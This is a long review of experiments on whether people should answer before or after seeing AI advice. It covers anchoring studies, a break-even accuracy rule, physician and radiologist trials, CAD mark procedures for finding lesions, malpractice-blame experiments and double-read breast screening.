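Wang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on whatever comes first. But anchoring alone should also have reduced the reviews' influence when they came second, and it didn't. A simpler explanation is that a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews, while the reviews still add detail for someone who has read only a summary. There was also no correct rating, so the experiment shows how far people moved but not whether they were right to.

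It does suggest that people are poor judges of what has influenced them. In about 28% of cases, the summary influenced a person more than the reviews did, but the person ranked the reviews as more helpful.

Position mattered less in a larger experiment on search engines. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages about debated health issues. An AI summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes slightly more than one in the middle. Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

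None of these experiments directly compares the human-first order with an AI-first order for judgments that have a correct answer. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a planned laboratory experiment that will make this comparison with a forecasting task and also test warnings about the AI's accuracy.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an organisation is choosing between concurrent display and the human-first order, and the AI is right with probability p. Suppose also that answering first makes people more accurate when the advice is wrong and less accurate when it is right. The human-first order then improves overall accuracy only if

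gain on wrong-advice cases × (1 − p) > loss on right-advice cases × p

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) shows that the gain must be more than p ÷ (1 − p) times the loss. For an AI that is right 92.5% of the time, as in the face-matching experiments, the gain must be more than about 12.3 times the loss (0.925 ÷ 0.075). For an AI that is right 70% of the time, it must be more than about 2.3 times the loss (0.7 ÷ 0.3).

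If answering first raised accuracy by 15 percentage points when the AI's advice is wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the advice is right, whether it helped overall would depend on how accurate the AI is. In 1,000 cases with the 92.5% accurate AI, answering first would prevent about 11 errors and add about 28. With the 70% accurate AI, it would prevent 45 and add 21.

A very accurate AI also limits how much changing the order can improve overall accuracy. With concurrent display, participants in the face-matching experiment were wrong on 28% of the pairs where the AI was wrong. An order that eliminated all of those errors would still lower overall accuracy if it reduced accuracy on the other pairs by more than 2.3 points.

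In the meal experiment the AI was right 75% of the time, so for forcing to break even, the accuracy gain on wrong-advice meals had to be three times the loss on right-advice meals. The published averages imply that the loss was about 5 points, both for choosing the ingredient to remove and for getting the whole answer right. The gain was 19 points for the ingredient but only 6 for the whole answer, so forcing came out very slightly ahead on the ingredient and slightly behind on the whole answer.

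The rule also holds when the effects are reversed. Showing advice only when it disagreed with the person's answer cut errors from 6.0% to 4.3% when the advice was right and raised them from 28% to 38% when it was wrong. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, so this meant about nine fewer errors per 1,000 pairs. With the same error rates, an AI that was right 70% of the time would have led to about 16 more errors per 1,000 pairs. The two orders would have led to the same number of errors if the AI had been right about 85% of the time.

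Those rates would probably change, though. Kokje and colleagues cite research showing that people adjust how much they rely on an AI to its accuracy, even when nobody tells them how accurate it is. An organisation therefore needs to measure the gain and the loss with the AI it intends to use, on its own kind of cases. The rule also leaves out the extra time it takes to answer twice.

### When one error costs more

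So far every error has counted equally. If an error on a wrong-advice case counted five times as much as one on a right-advice case, the ratio required with the 92.5%-accurate AI would fall from 12.3 to about 2.5, and the human-first order in the example would be worth using.

However, how serious an error is rarely depends on whether it came from overreliance or underreliance. At passport control, the more serious mistake is letting an impostor through. An officer can make it by accepting a wrong "match" from the AI (overreliance) or by rejecting a correct "mismatch" (underreliance). Researchers therefore have to count accepted impostors separately from rejected genuine travelers.

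In the example in which answering first prevents 11 errors and adds 28, suppose that letting an impostor through does ten times as much harm as stopping an honest traveller. If nine of the 11 prevented errors and three of the 28 added ones involve impostors, answering first prevents 92 units of harm (9 × 10 + 2) and adds 55 (3 × 10 + 25), so it reduces total harm despite producing more errors. If ten of the added errors involve impostors, it adds 118 units (10 × 10 + 18) and increases total harm.

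Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk settings such as passport control, because scepticism about the AI is more useful there. That holds only if the scepticism mostly prevents the more serious mistake. But an officer who becomes more sceptical of the AI's "mismatch" warnings will let more impostors through.

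## Clinicians making diagnoses: AI as first or second opinion

Few people in those experiments had any training in the task. Clinicians are trained to diagnose, which should help them recognise bad advice but may also make them slower to give up a diagnosis they have already made.

### A trial with 70 physicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine, to get an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so the AI couldn't have been trained on them. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored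 each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

The AI was GPT-4 with a long set of custom instructions. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system and saw its analysis before writing their own. They could read the case beforehand, so this was close to concurrent display. The 43 physicians in the human-first group first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and revised or kept what they had written.

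| | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 146 | 75% |
| Human-first, final answers | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

Clinicians did clearly better with AI than with ordinary resources, whether they saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. The 75% figure comes from the human-first group's answers before they saw the AI's, so some of that group's improvement may be due to taking a second look.

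The 3-point difference between the orders was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. The researchers planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Still, the interval makes it unlikely that having clinicians answer before seeing the AI's answer was better by more than about 2 points.

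The paper gives the AI's score on its own as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 87% is a mean, and the 90% is probably the median of 89.5% mentioned in the discussion, rounded. The physicians' scores are also means, so 87% is the figure to compare them with. It is a rough figure because it is based on 30 of the AI's answers, and because the AI proposed seven unranked next steps, of which the graders counted the first three, while physicians could give three. On these figures, physicians in the AI-first group scored 85%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI, so their score is not evidence that they caught its mistakes.

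The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most directly. The difference is about a third of a point on a four-point scale. It was a secondary result, and the test treated the cases as unrelated even though each physician contributed several, which tends to make a difference look more certain than it is. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

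The two groups differed in more than order. The system was supposed to show the human-first group a comparison of the two analyses automatically, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see it. The AI sometimes copied the answers that human-first physicians had pasted in, and a few of those physicians didn't follow the procedure. A better-built human-first system might therefore have closed some of the gap.

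Even so, physicians who had committed to an answer made use of the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models are much more capable, so following the AI instead of rejecting it would probably benefit physicians more with a current system.

### Veterinary radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Everett and colleagues were partly responding to signs of anchoring that Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 among 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven worked with concurrent display and eight in the human-first order. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle.

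Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of possible findings when they saw the AI's answers from the start, and on 89% when they answered first. The difference is small partly because about 93% of the possible findings were absent, and radiologists and the AI easily agreed on most of those. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the AI's answers from the start and 65% of the time if they answered first.

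Comparing findings just below and just above the 60% threshold tests the AI's influence better than measuring agreement does. A finding scored 59% hardly differs from one scored 60%, and the radiologists could see the scores, so the red triangle added no information. Yet the share of findings they reported jumped at the threshold, by an estimated 24 percentage points with concurrent display and 11 in the human-first order. The human-first group changed very few answers after seeing the AI's, so most of its jump probably occurred because findings just above the threshold were easier to see. The extra 13 points with concurrent display seem much more likely to reflect anchoring.

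Radiologists in the human-first group revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one that the AI had not flagged. Their final answers were therefore almost identical to what they would have reported without AI.

This stubbornness protected them when the AI was wrong and cost them when it was right. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the reference answers are most reliable:

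| | Concurrent display | Human-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Across all findings, the AI was right 94% of the time. At that rate, answering first would add about 19 errors per 1,000 findings and prevent about two. Actual overall accuracy was 91% when people saw the AI's answer from the start and 90% when they answered first, a difference too small to establish with 19 participants. The reference answers were majority votes among other radiologists, and the researchers had deliberately picked X-rays that those radiologists disagreed about.

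The difference between the groups also varied with the urgency of the finding. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it almost equally often (67% and 65%). For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% with concurrent display and 65% in the human-first order. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, but it suggests that radiologists already examine the most serious findings for themselves. If so, making them answer first would add little protection for those findings.

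Concurrent display also made radiologists more likely to say they would ask a colleague about a finding they reported but the AI had not flagged, which agreement rates don't measure. They said this 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the human-first group. They seem to have sometimes treated the conflict as a reason to get help, whereas radiologists who had already committed to an answer more often let it stand.

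### Breast ultrasound: the same output, before or after

The breast-ultrasound study by Barinov and colleagues found a larger difference between the orders. Three radiologists rated how likely each of 500 lumps was to be cancer. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign lump. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

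The radiologists averaged 0.75 alone, 0.78 when they saw the software's score after answering, and 0.82 when they saw it with the images. The software alone reached 0.86. Seeing the score from the start roughly doubled the radiologists' improvement, but they would have done better by adopting the software's score as their own.

The study is weak evidence about order, however. Its published significance tests compare each order only with unaided reading, not with the other order. The gain over unaided reading was significant for all three radiologists with concurrent display and for none with the human-first order. All three also did the human-first session first, so they had more practice with the software by the concurrent session. The later session included 50 cases without the software's score, which might have revealed a practice effect, but the researchers used these to measure each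 radiologist's consistency. Some of the researchers worked for Koios Medical, which makes the software. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that a larger study of Koios's software, with 15 physicians and 900 lesions, found a gain from 0.83 to 0.87, which is smaller than the gain Barinov and colleagues found with concurrent display.

Seeing the software's score from the start also made the radiologists' ratings more alike. Two radiologists who saw it agreed with each other more closely than a single radiologist, working without it, agreed with their own ratings from weeks earlier. Showing two readers the same score first would therefore reduce the benefit of having a second reader.

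### Knee scans and heart traces

In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues ran two experiments with a simulated AI. They expected the AI's early advice to bias doctors, but accuracy was higher when the advice came first. Their "AI-first" arrangement was concurrent display, since the advice appeared on the same page as the case.

In one experiment, 12 radiologists judged 240 knee MRI scans, half in each order. For half of the scans, the AI's answer came with a heat map showing which parts of the image had influenced it most. In the other experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists interpreted 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Of these participants, 21 answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis and 23 saw it from the start.

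| | Doctors alone | Human-first order | Concurrent display | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, answer only | 80% | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| Knee MRI, answer and heat map | 80% | 78% | 85% | 80% |
| ECG, residents | 45% | 63% | 83% | 70% |
| ECG, specialists | 66% | 68% | 82% | 70% |

In the knee experiment, order had a significant effect overall, but the table (which averages over more and less experienced radiologists) shows that the effect came from the scans with heat maps. Accuracy was about the same in both orders without heat maps, but with them, radiologists who answered first ended up slightly less accurate than they had been alone. Cabitza and colleagues found that heat maps made these radiologists more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so answering first didn't protect them from a persuasive but mistaken explanation.

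The ECG results are more striking and harder to explain. Even if the residents accepted every correct answer from an AI that was right 70% of the time, they would still have had to be right in 43% of the cases where it was wrong to reach 83%. On their own they were right only 45% of the time, so the AI's wrong answers would have had to do them almost no harm. Perhaps the simulated AI's mistakes were unusually easy to spot. The group that saw its diagnosis from the start may also have been more skilled by chance, which nobody can check because its members never gave unaided answers.

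Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who answer first become attached to their answer, while seeing another interpretation first prompts them to think harder about the case. They didn't test either idea. They still recommend having doctors answer first when a hospital introduces an AI system, and periodically afterward, because the unaided answers show whether doctors are losing skill and whether the AI is changing decisions for the better.

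### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists use AI predictions. Their 227 participants estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history.

The experiment doesn't compare the human-first order with concurrent display. One group of 35 radiologists read 50 cases unaided and then read them all again with the AI's predictions, but everyone in that group followed the same sequence. Agarwal and colleagues report no sign of "order effects" on diagnostic quality, but the term here refers to whether radiologists worked through the cases with AI before or after the cases without it.

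The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Yet their average accuracy didn't improve. Accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, so they could contribute information that the AI didn't have.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

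log odds of the final answer = 0.88 × log odds from own reading + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence

Someone combining two independent sources correctly would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist's own reading suggests a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by 10. The correct combined probability is about 71%, but the fitted weights give only 35%. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, described this as "automation neglect."

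Underweighting alone would make the AI less helpful, but it wouldn't make radiologists worse than they were without it. The harm comes from also treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it is based on the same X-ray. The conditions in the main analysis were present in about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 30% seems like a reason to suspect disease. But a radiologist who already suspects it because of a hazy patch may be counting that patch twice. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas a calculation that allowed for the overlap would have lowered them.

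Answering first doesn't obviously correct either mistake. A written first answer records what the radiologist believed, but not how much of the AI's evidence is new. If radiologists already give the AI too little weight, an order that makes them follow it even less will tend to lower their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

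The reference answers came from five chest specialists, and how much weight the AI deserved depends on that choice. When the researchers instead used the consensus of the other participants who had seen the clinical history as the reference, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of the radiologists. By that standard, radiologists had better reason to be cautious about the AI.

### Why the results differ

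The effect of order on accuracy depends largely on how accurate the AI is compared with the clinicians. In the trial with physicians, the AI scored 12 points higher than physicians using ordinary resources, and the ultrasound software was much more accurate than all three radiologists. When the gap is that wide, an order that leads people to follow the AI more will usually raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad. In the knee experiment, the AI was no better than the radiologists, and the order hardly mattered without heat maps. The ECG experiment doesn't fit this pattern. The AI was only slightly better than the specialists, but they did far better when they saw its diagnosis from the start.

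Expertise affects how willing clinicians are to revise their answers. Among the ECG readers who answered first, the AI's diagnosis raised residents' accuracy by 18 points and specialists' by only two. The veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, were similarly reluctant to revise their answers. But years of experience made no significant difference in the trial with physicians, so willingness to revise may depend on whether clinicians have reason to think they know better than the AI on the particular task.

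The task matters because advice can either add to an answer or contradict it. Barinov and colleagues point out that software for finding lesions can suggest another place to look, which a radiologist can accept without withdrawing anything. Software that judges whether a lump is cancer may contradict the radiologist's conclusion. The physicians had both kinds of task. They could add a disease to their list of possibilities without admitting a mistake, but they had to abandon their final diagnosis to accept a different one. This may be why the orders differed on the final diagnosis and next steps, but by only 0.4 points on the evidence for and against each possibility.

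The interface also determines how much work it takes to reconsider. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists had to go back through a list of 33 findings they had just completed. Everett and colleagues' physicians got a written critique of their reasoning and had to decide whether to revise. In an earlier trial with the same kind of cases and scoring, physicians who used GPT-4 without the custom instructions did not improve significantly, although the AI alone did about as well as in the later trial. Physicians in the later trial had more experience with such tools, which may account for some of the difference. But their scores rose by 7 to 10 points after using the custom system, whether they or the AI answered first, so how an AI presents and discusses its answer may matter more than whether the physician answers first.

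## Finding lesions in scans: second-reader, concurrent and first-reader marks

Before radiologists can diagnose a lesion, they have to find it, perhaps among hundreds of CT images that show nothing wrong. Software that marks possible lesions therefore affects where they look as well as what they conclude.

### Looking and recognising

Radiologists can miss an abnormality because they never look at it (a search error) or because they look at it without recognising it (a decision error). Marks mainly help with search errors. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students’ self-monitoring and learning* cites evidence that radiologists look longer at places where they miss an abnormality than at places where they find one, so not every miss is a search error.

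Search errors are common because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, the useful field of view for finding lung nodules is about 5 degrees wide on a chest X-ray and 2.7 degrees on CT, where a nodule appears and disappears as the radiologist scrolls. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* describes some radiologists as "drillers", who fix their eyes on one quarter of the lung and scroll through it, and others as "scanners", who search each image before moving to the next. Drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules, though they tended to be more experienced.

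### Three reading procedures

Suppose a chest CT contains two nodules. The software has marked one of them, plus three harmless blood vessels.

With *second-reader* marks, the radiologist searches the whole scan before switching on the marks, so the unmarked nodule gets a full search without distraction.

With *concurrent* marks, the radiologist is still supposed to search the whole scan but can go straight to the four marks and may search the rest less carefully.

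With *first-reader* marks, the radiologist inspects only the places the software marked, so their sensitivity can't exceed the software's. If the software marks 90 of 100 nodules, a radiologist who recognises 80 of those finds 80, and even a perfect radiologist could find only 90. Some versions therefore have the radiologist look quickly through the unmarked areas too.

### Where the eyes go

In the pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays with and without concurrent boxes. The researchers simulated software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists those figures.

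When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. With the boxes, they also looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, so the boxes did not narrow their search. However, all three radiologists read the films with boxes in the first session, so some of the extra looking may have come from unfamiliarity with the task.

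The radiologists differed greatly, which the averages don't show. One agreed with the boxes on 95% of the films. In the session without boxes, this radiologist found eight of the 12 nodules on films where the software drew no box, but in the session with boxes found only two. On 12 healthy films with a wrong box, the number this radiologist correctly cleared fell from seven to two. The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unboxed nodules in the session with boxes. They also searched more of the lungs, with their eyes typically covering 86% and 74% on the correctly boxed films, compared with 53% for the first radiologist. Three people are too few to show that a narrow search causes overreliance, but a radiologist who looks at half the lung has little chance of noticing what the software missed.

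Boxes may affect searches differently on other kinds of image. Matsumoto and colleagues cite a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which AI support improved radiologists' accuracy, and made them look longer at lesions and cover less of the breast. An experiment on CT colonography, a CT scan of the large bowel, used videos that each contained a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous. HospiMedica's *CAD Markers During Concurrent Reading of CT Colonography Images Studied* (2015) reports that 17 experienced and 25 inexperienced readers took part. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that marks drew the readers' attention to polyps sooner.

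Knowing that second-reader marks will follow could make people search a scan less thoroughly. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this with non-experts in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* According to a later paper by the psychologist Melina Kunar, participants' eyes covered less of the image before the marks appeared than when they expected no marks. If radiologists do the same, their unaided search in the human-first order is less careful than it would be if they were working alone.

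### Early marks against late marks

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested whether marks are still useful when readers see them only after giving a first answer. Twenty people with no mammography training each searched 1,000 mammograms with the marks visible from the start, and 1,000 in which they answered, saw the marks and answered again. One mammogram in ten had a cancer pasted onto it. The simulated software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20% and showed no mark for the other 20%. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

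| Cancers missed | Marks from the start | Marks after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 29% | 21% |
| Where the mark was correct | 6% | 11% |

False alarms did not differ significantly. Answering first helped most when the mark was in the wrong place and did harm when it was correct. Advocates of the human-first order usually predict this pattern, but the face-matching experiment found the opposite.

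The break-even rule shows how much the result depends on the software. Per 100 cancers, answering first led to three more misses among the 60 with a correct mark and eight fewer overall, so it must have prevented 11 among the other 40. That is a gain of 27.5 percentage points against a loss of 5. At those rates, concurrent marks would be better once the software marked more than about 85% of cancers correctly. (If the published averages give each kind of mark equal weight, the figure is nearer 75%.)

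Participants may also have got credit for cancers they hadn't found. They answered only whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so accepting a mark in the wrong place counted as correct if the image had a cancer elsewhere. The second answer took only about half a second on average, too short for much of a new search, and Kunar suspects that some people simply trusted the mark. But trust alone should also have increased false alarms on healthy images with a wrong mark, and there was no such increase.

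Participants' measured ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue was no better overall when they answered first. They became more willing to say that a cancer was present, which would normally increase false alarms as well. Kunar calls this combination of results puzzling. Participants also looked at each image twice when they answered first, and no group looked twice without marks.

In a companion experiment, people could choose whether to see the marks after answering. They asked to see them on 34% of images, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present. They missed more cancers than when the marks were visible from the start (32% versus 26%), but had a lower false-alarm rate (17% versus 30%).

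### CT colonography

A better test of the second-reader and concurrent procedures used trained radiologists and real software, though the software is now old. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, combined data from two studies run by Medicsight, the software's maker. They compared results on 102 scans, 56 from patients with at least one polyp. Sixteen experienced radiologists read the scans unaided, with second-reader marks and with concurrent marks, in random order and at least a month apart. Ten radiologists who were new to CT colonography read them unaided and then, two months later, with concurrent marks.

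| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, unaided | 57.5% | 91.0% |
| Experienced, second-reader marks | 64.4% | 89.0% |
| Experienced, concurrent marks | 62.1% | 88.3% |
| Inexperienced, unaided | 39.1% | 94.1% |
| Inexperienced, concurrent marks | 53.2% | 88.0% |

Sensitivity here is per patient, not per polyp. Among experienced radiologists, it rose by 6.9 points with second-reader marks (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11.2) and by 4.6 points with concurrent marks (−0.2 to 9.3). Only the second-reader gain was statistically significant, but the gains differ by 2.3 points and their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the results don't show that the second-reader procedure was better.

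The difference was larger for polyps of at least 6 mm. Experienced radiologists found 9.1 percentage points more of these polyps with second-reader marks than they did unaided, and 3.0 points more with concurrent marks. Some of the second-reader gain may have come from looking twice, since the unaided reading involved only one search.

Boone and colleagues also combined sensitivity and specificity into a single measure of net benefit. They counted one extra correct detection as worth six extra false alarms, because earlier research had found that patients and health professionals valued them that way. They also assumed that a quarter of the people screened have polyps, or three people without polyps for every person with them. Each point of lost specificity therefore counts half as much as a point of gained sensitivity (3 ÷ 6). On this measure, experienced radiologists gained 6.0 points with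 second-reader marks and 3.2 with concurrent marks.

Inexperienced radiologists gained 11.2 points with concurrent marks, but they still identified fewer patients with polyps than experienced radiologists did unaided. Nobody tested them with second-reader marks. Boone and colleagues expected them to benefit from second-reader marks at least as much as experienced radiologists had. That is plausible, but a hospital can't determine from it which procedure suits its trainees.

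First-reader marks attracted interest because screening programmes have many scans to read and second-reader marks add work. But colonography software targeted polyps and could miss large masses, including cancers. To address this, Regge, Iussich and colleagues (2014), in *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography*, describe a method in which the radiologist first inspects only the marked places, then looks quickly through the unmarked parts of the bowel for masses and other large lesions. They expected this method to find more than unaided reading and to match the sensitivity of second-reader marks in less time.

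After two preliminary studies, they adopted the procedure for a trial in northern Italy that planned to invite 20,000 people. But the trial was designed to compare CT colonography with sigmoidoscopy, in which a doctor examines the lower bowel with a flexible camera. All the CT scans were to be read the same way, so the trial can't show whether first-reader marks with a quick check are as good as the other procedures. The check also depends on the lesions the software misses being large enough to see at a glance, and small lung nodules are not.

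### Lung nodules

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, collected seven studies of nodule detection on chest CT, covering 805 patients. One of the studies tested both second-reader and concurrent marks, so it counts twice here:

| | Studies | Sensitivity unaided | Sensitivity with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-reader marks | 5 | 21–74% | 38–86% |
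| Concurrent marks | 3 | 64–72% | 80–84% |

Only three of the studies published enough data to combine. Together they gave a risk ratio of 1.39, so radiologists found 39% more nodules with marks than without. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 79% more, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats the readings as unrelated, even though the same radiologists read the same scans with and without marks.

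The three studies' results also varied widely, with an I² (the share of variation between results that reflects real differences and not chance) of 95%. Some of this variation comes from using a ratio. A 14-point gain that takes a radiologist from 21% to 35% is a ratio of 1.67, but one from 72% to 86% is a ratio of 1.19. When the reviewers measured the gain in percentage points instead, the average was 14 (confidence interval 11 to 18) and I² was 47%. The percentage-point average is more useful to a hospital, but it still combines different ways of using the marks.

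The table doesn't show which procedure works better either. The concurrent studies, whose results look more consistent, all dated from 2020 to 2022 and used newer software. The second-reader studies went back to 2010 and included older programs, and their readers had one to 25 years' experience. A radiologist who starts at 21% with an old program and one who starts at 72% with a newer one differ in much more than when the marks appeared. The reviewers suggest that second-reader marks may suit screening where finding every nodule matters most, but they describe this as exploratory, and their sensitivity figures don't establish it. Gleeson and colleagues mention several earlier chest CT studies, often limited to a single task, in which readers performed slightly worse with concurrent marks than with second-reader marks.

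Four of the five studies that counted false positives also found more of them with marks, from one extra in every 20 scans to almost two extra per scan. Not every extra nodule is worth finding. Sensitivity rose by about 16 points for the smallest nodules, which screening guidelines generally advise radiologists not to act on, and by about 13.5 points for nodules of roughly 6 to 10 mm, which can need follow-up.

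All seven studies appeared by 2022, so they provide little evidence about current software. Newer research doesn't provide it either. Matsumoto and colleagues compared concurrent boxes only with no boxes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) found that pairing one human reader with AI could reduce human work while keeping accuracy comparable in some settings. But the AI in that study graded eye photographs independently, with arbitration of disagreements, rather than directing a radiologist's search with marks.

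### How jurors see a missed lesion

A radiologist who misses a lesion that the software marked may have to defend the miss in court. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested whether the reading procedure affects how people assign blame. Their paper appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and the preprint is titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*.

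The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the patient's brain CT as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. Doctors then gave a drug that makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it once before and once after seeing the result, and missed the bleed both times.

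When the radiologist had read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (75%) said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it twice. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear what persuaded people. The radiologist who read the scan twice may have seemed more diligent because of the extra reading or because of forming an opinion without the AI. Testing a third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result visible both times, would separate the two explanations. The participants also answered after reading a short summary, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors.

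Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in an earlier experiment by the same team, half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, which is close to the 53%. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may therefore remove most of the extra blame for contradicting an AI that turned out to be right, although this compares two separate experiments. In the earlier experiment, telling participants how often the AI's "clear" results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people otherwise assume AI is more accurate than it is.

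Fear of blame could affect what radiologists report. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists, 32% said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such pressure discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI and leads to unnecessary follow-up tests for patients. Recording an answer first might reduce that pressure if it makes disagreement easier to defend, but no one in the experiment read scans while facing the risk of a lawsuit.

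The experiment doesn't show that reading twice prevents missed bleeds, since the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. It also didn't test what happens when a radiologist finds a bleed, sees that the AI has cleared the scan and withdraws the finding. The first answer would then be evidence against the radiologist, because it would show they had seen the bleed before the AI's result changed their mind.

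## Placing AI in double-read breast screening

Most of the hospitals described so far had one radiologist's judgment to protect from the AI's influence. European breast screening programmes usually have two readers examine each woman's mammograms before deciding whether to recall her for more tests. A programme can therefore add AI at several points, which differ in who has already answered when the AI's answer appears.

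### What the second reader sees

In double reading, a woman gets a normal result if both readers clear her mammograms. If they disagree, many programmes send the case to arbitration by a third reader or a panel. European guidance used to recommend blinding the second reader to the first reader's decision, but the latest version recommends it only in research.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded reading using the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres. The screening software could hide the first reader's decision by showing the word "Entered" instead, and did so for 34% of the women.

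When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% of the time if they couldn't. When the first reader cleared her, the second reader wanted to recall her 2.3% of the time either way. Seeing the first reader's decision seems to have swayed second readers only when it was a recall. This may be because first readers clear about 95% of mammograms, so knowing that one was cleared gives the second reader little information.

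If first readers recall 1,000 such women, about 300 cases go to arbitration when the second reader is blinded and about 250 when they are not. Without blinding, then, about 50 more women at most centres go straight to further tests without a third opinion, because both readers agreed to recall them.

After arbitration, the recall rate was 3.96% with blinded reading and 4.16% without it. A slightly larger share of recalled women had cancer with blinded reading (22.1% versus 20.6%), and the cancer detection rate was nearly the same (8.8 versus 8.6 per 1,000 women).

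These differences may have other causes, because the comparison is mostly between centres. Only six centres used both practices to any extent. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% versus 5.35%), even though the second reader had not yet made a decision. That gap of 0.26 points is larger than the final gap of 0.20. First readers may behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their answer, or the centres may have differed. Recall was also lower with blinding at the six centres that used both practices, but readers there chose when to use it.

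The finding that second readers agreed more often is harder to explain away, because first readers who recall more women presumably include more doubtful cases, which should make second readers agree less often.

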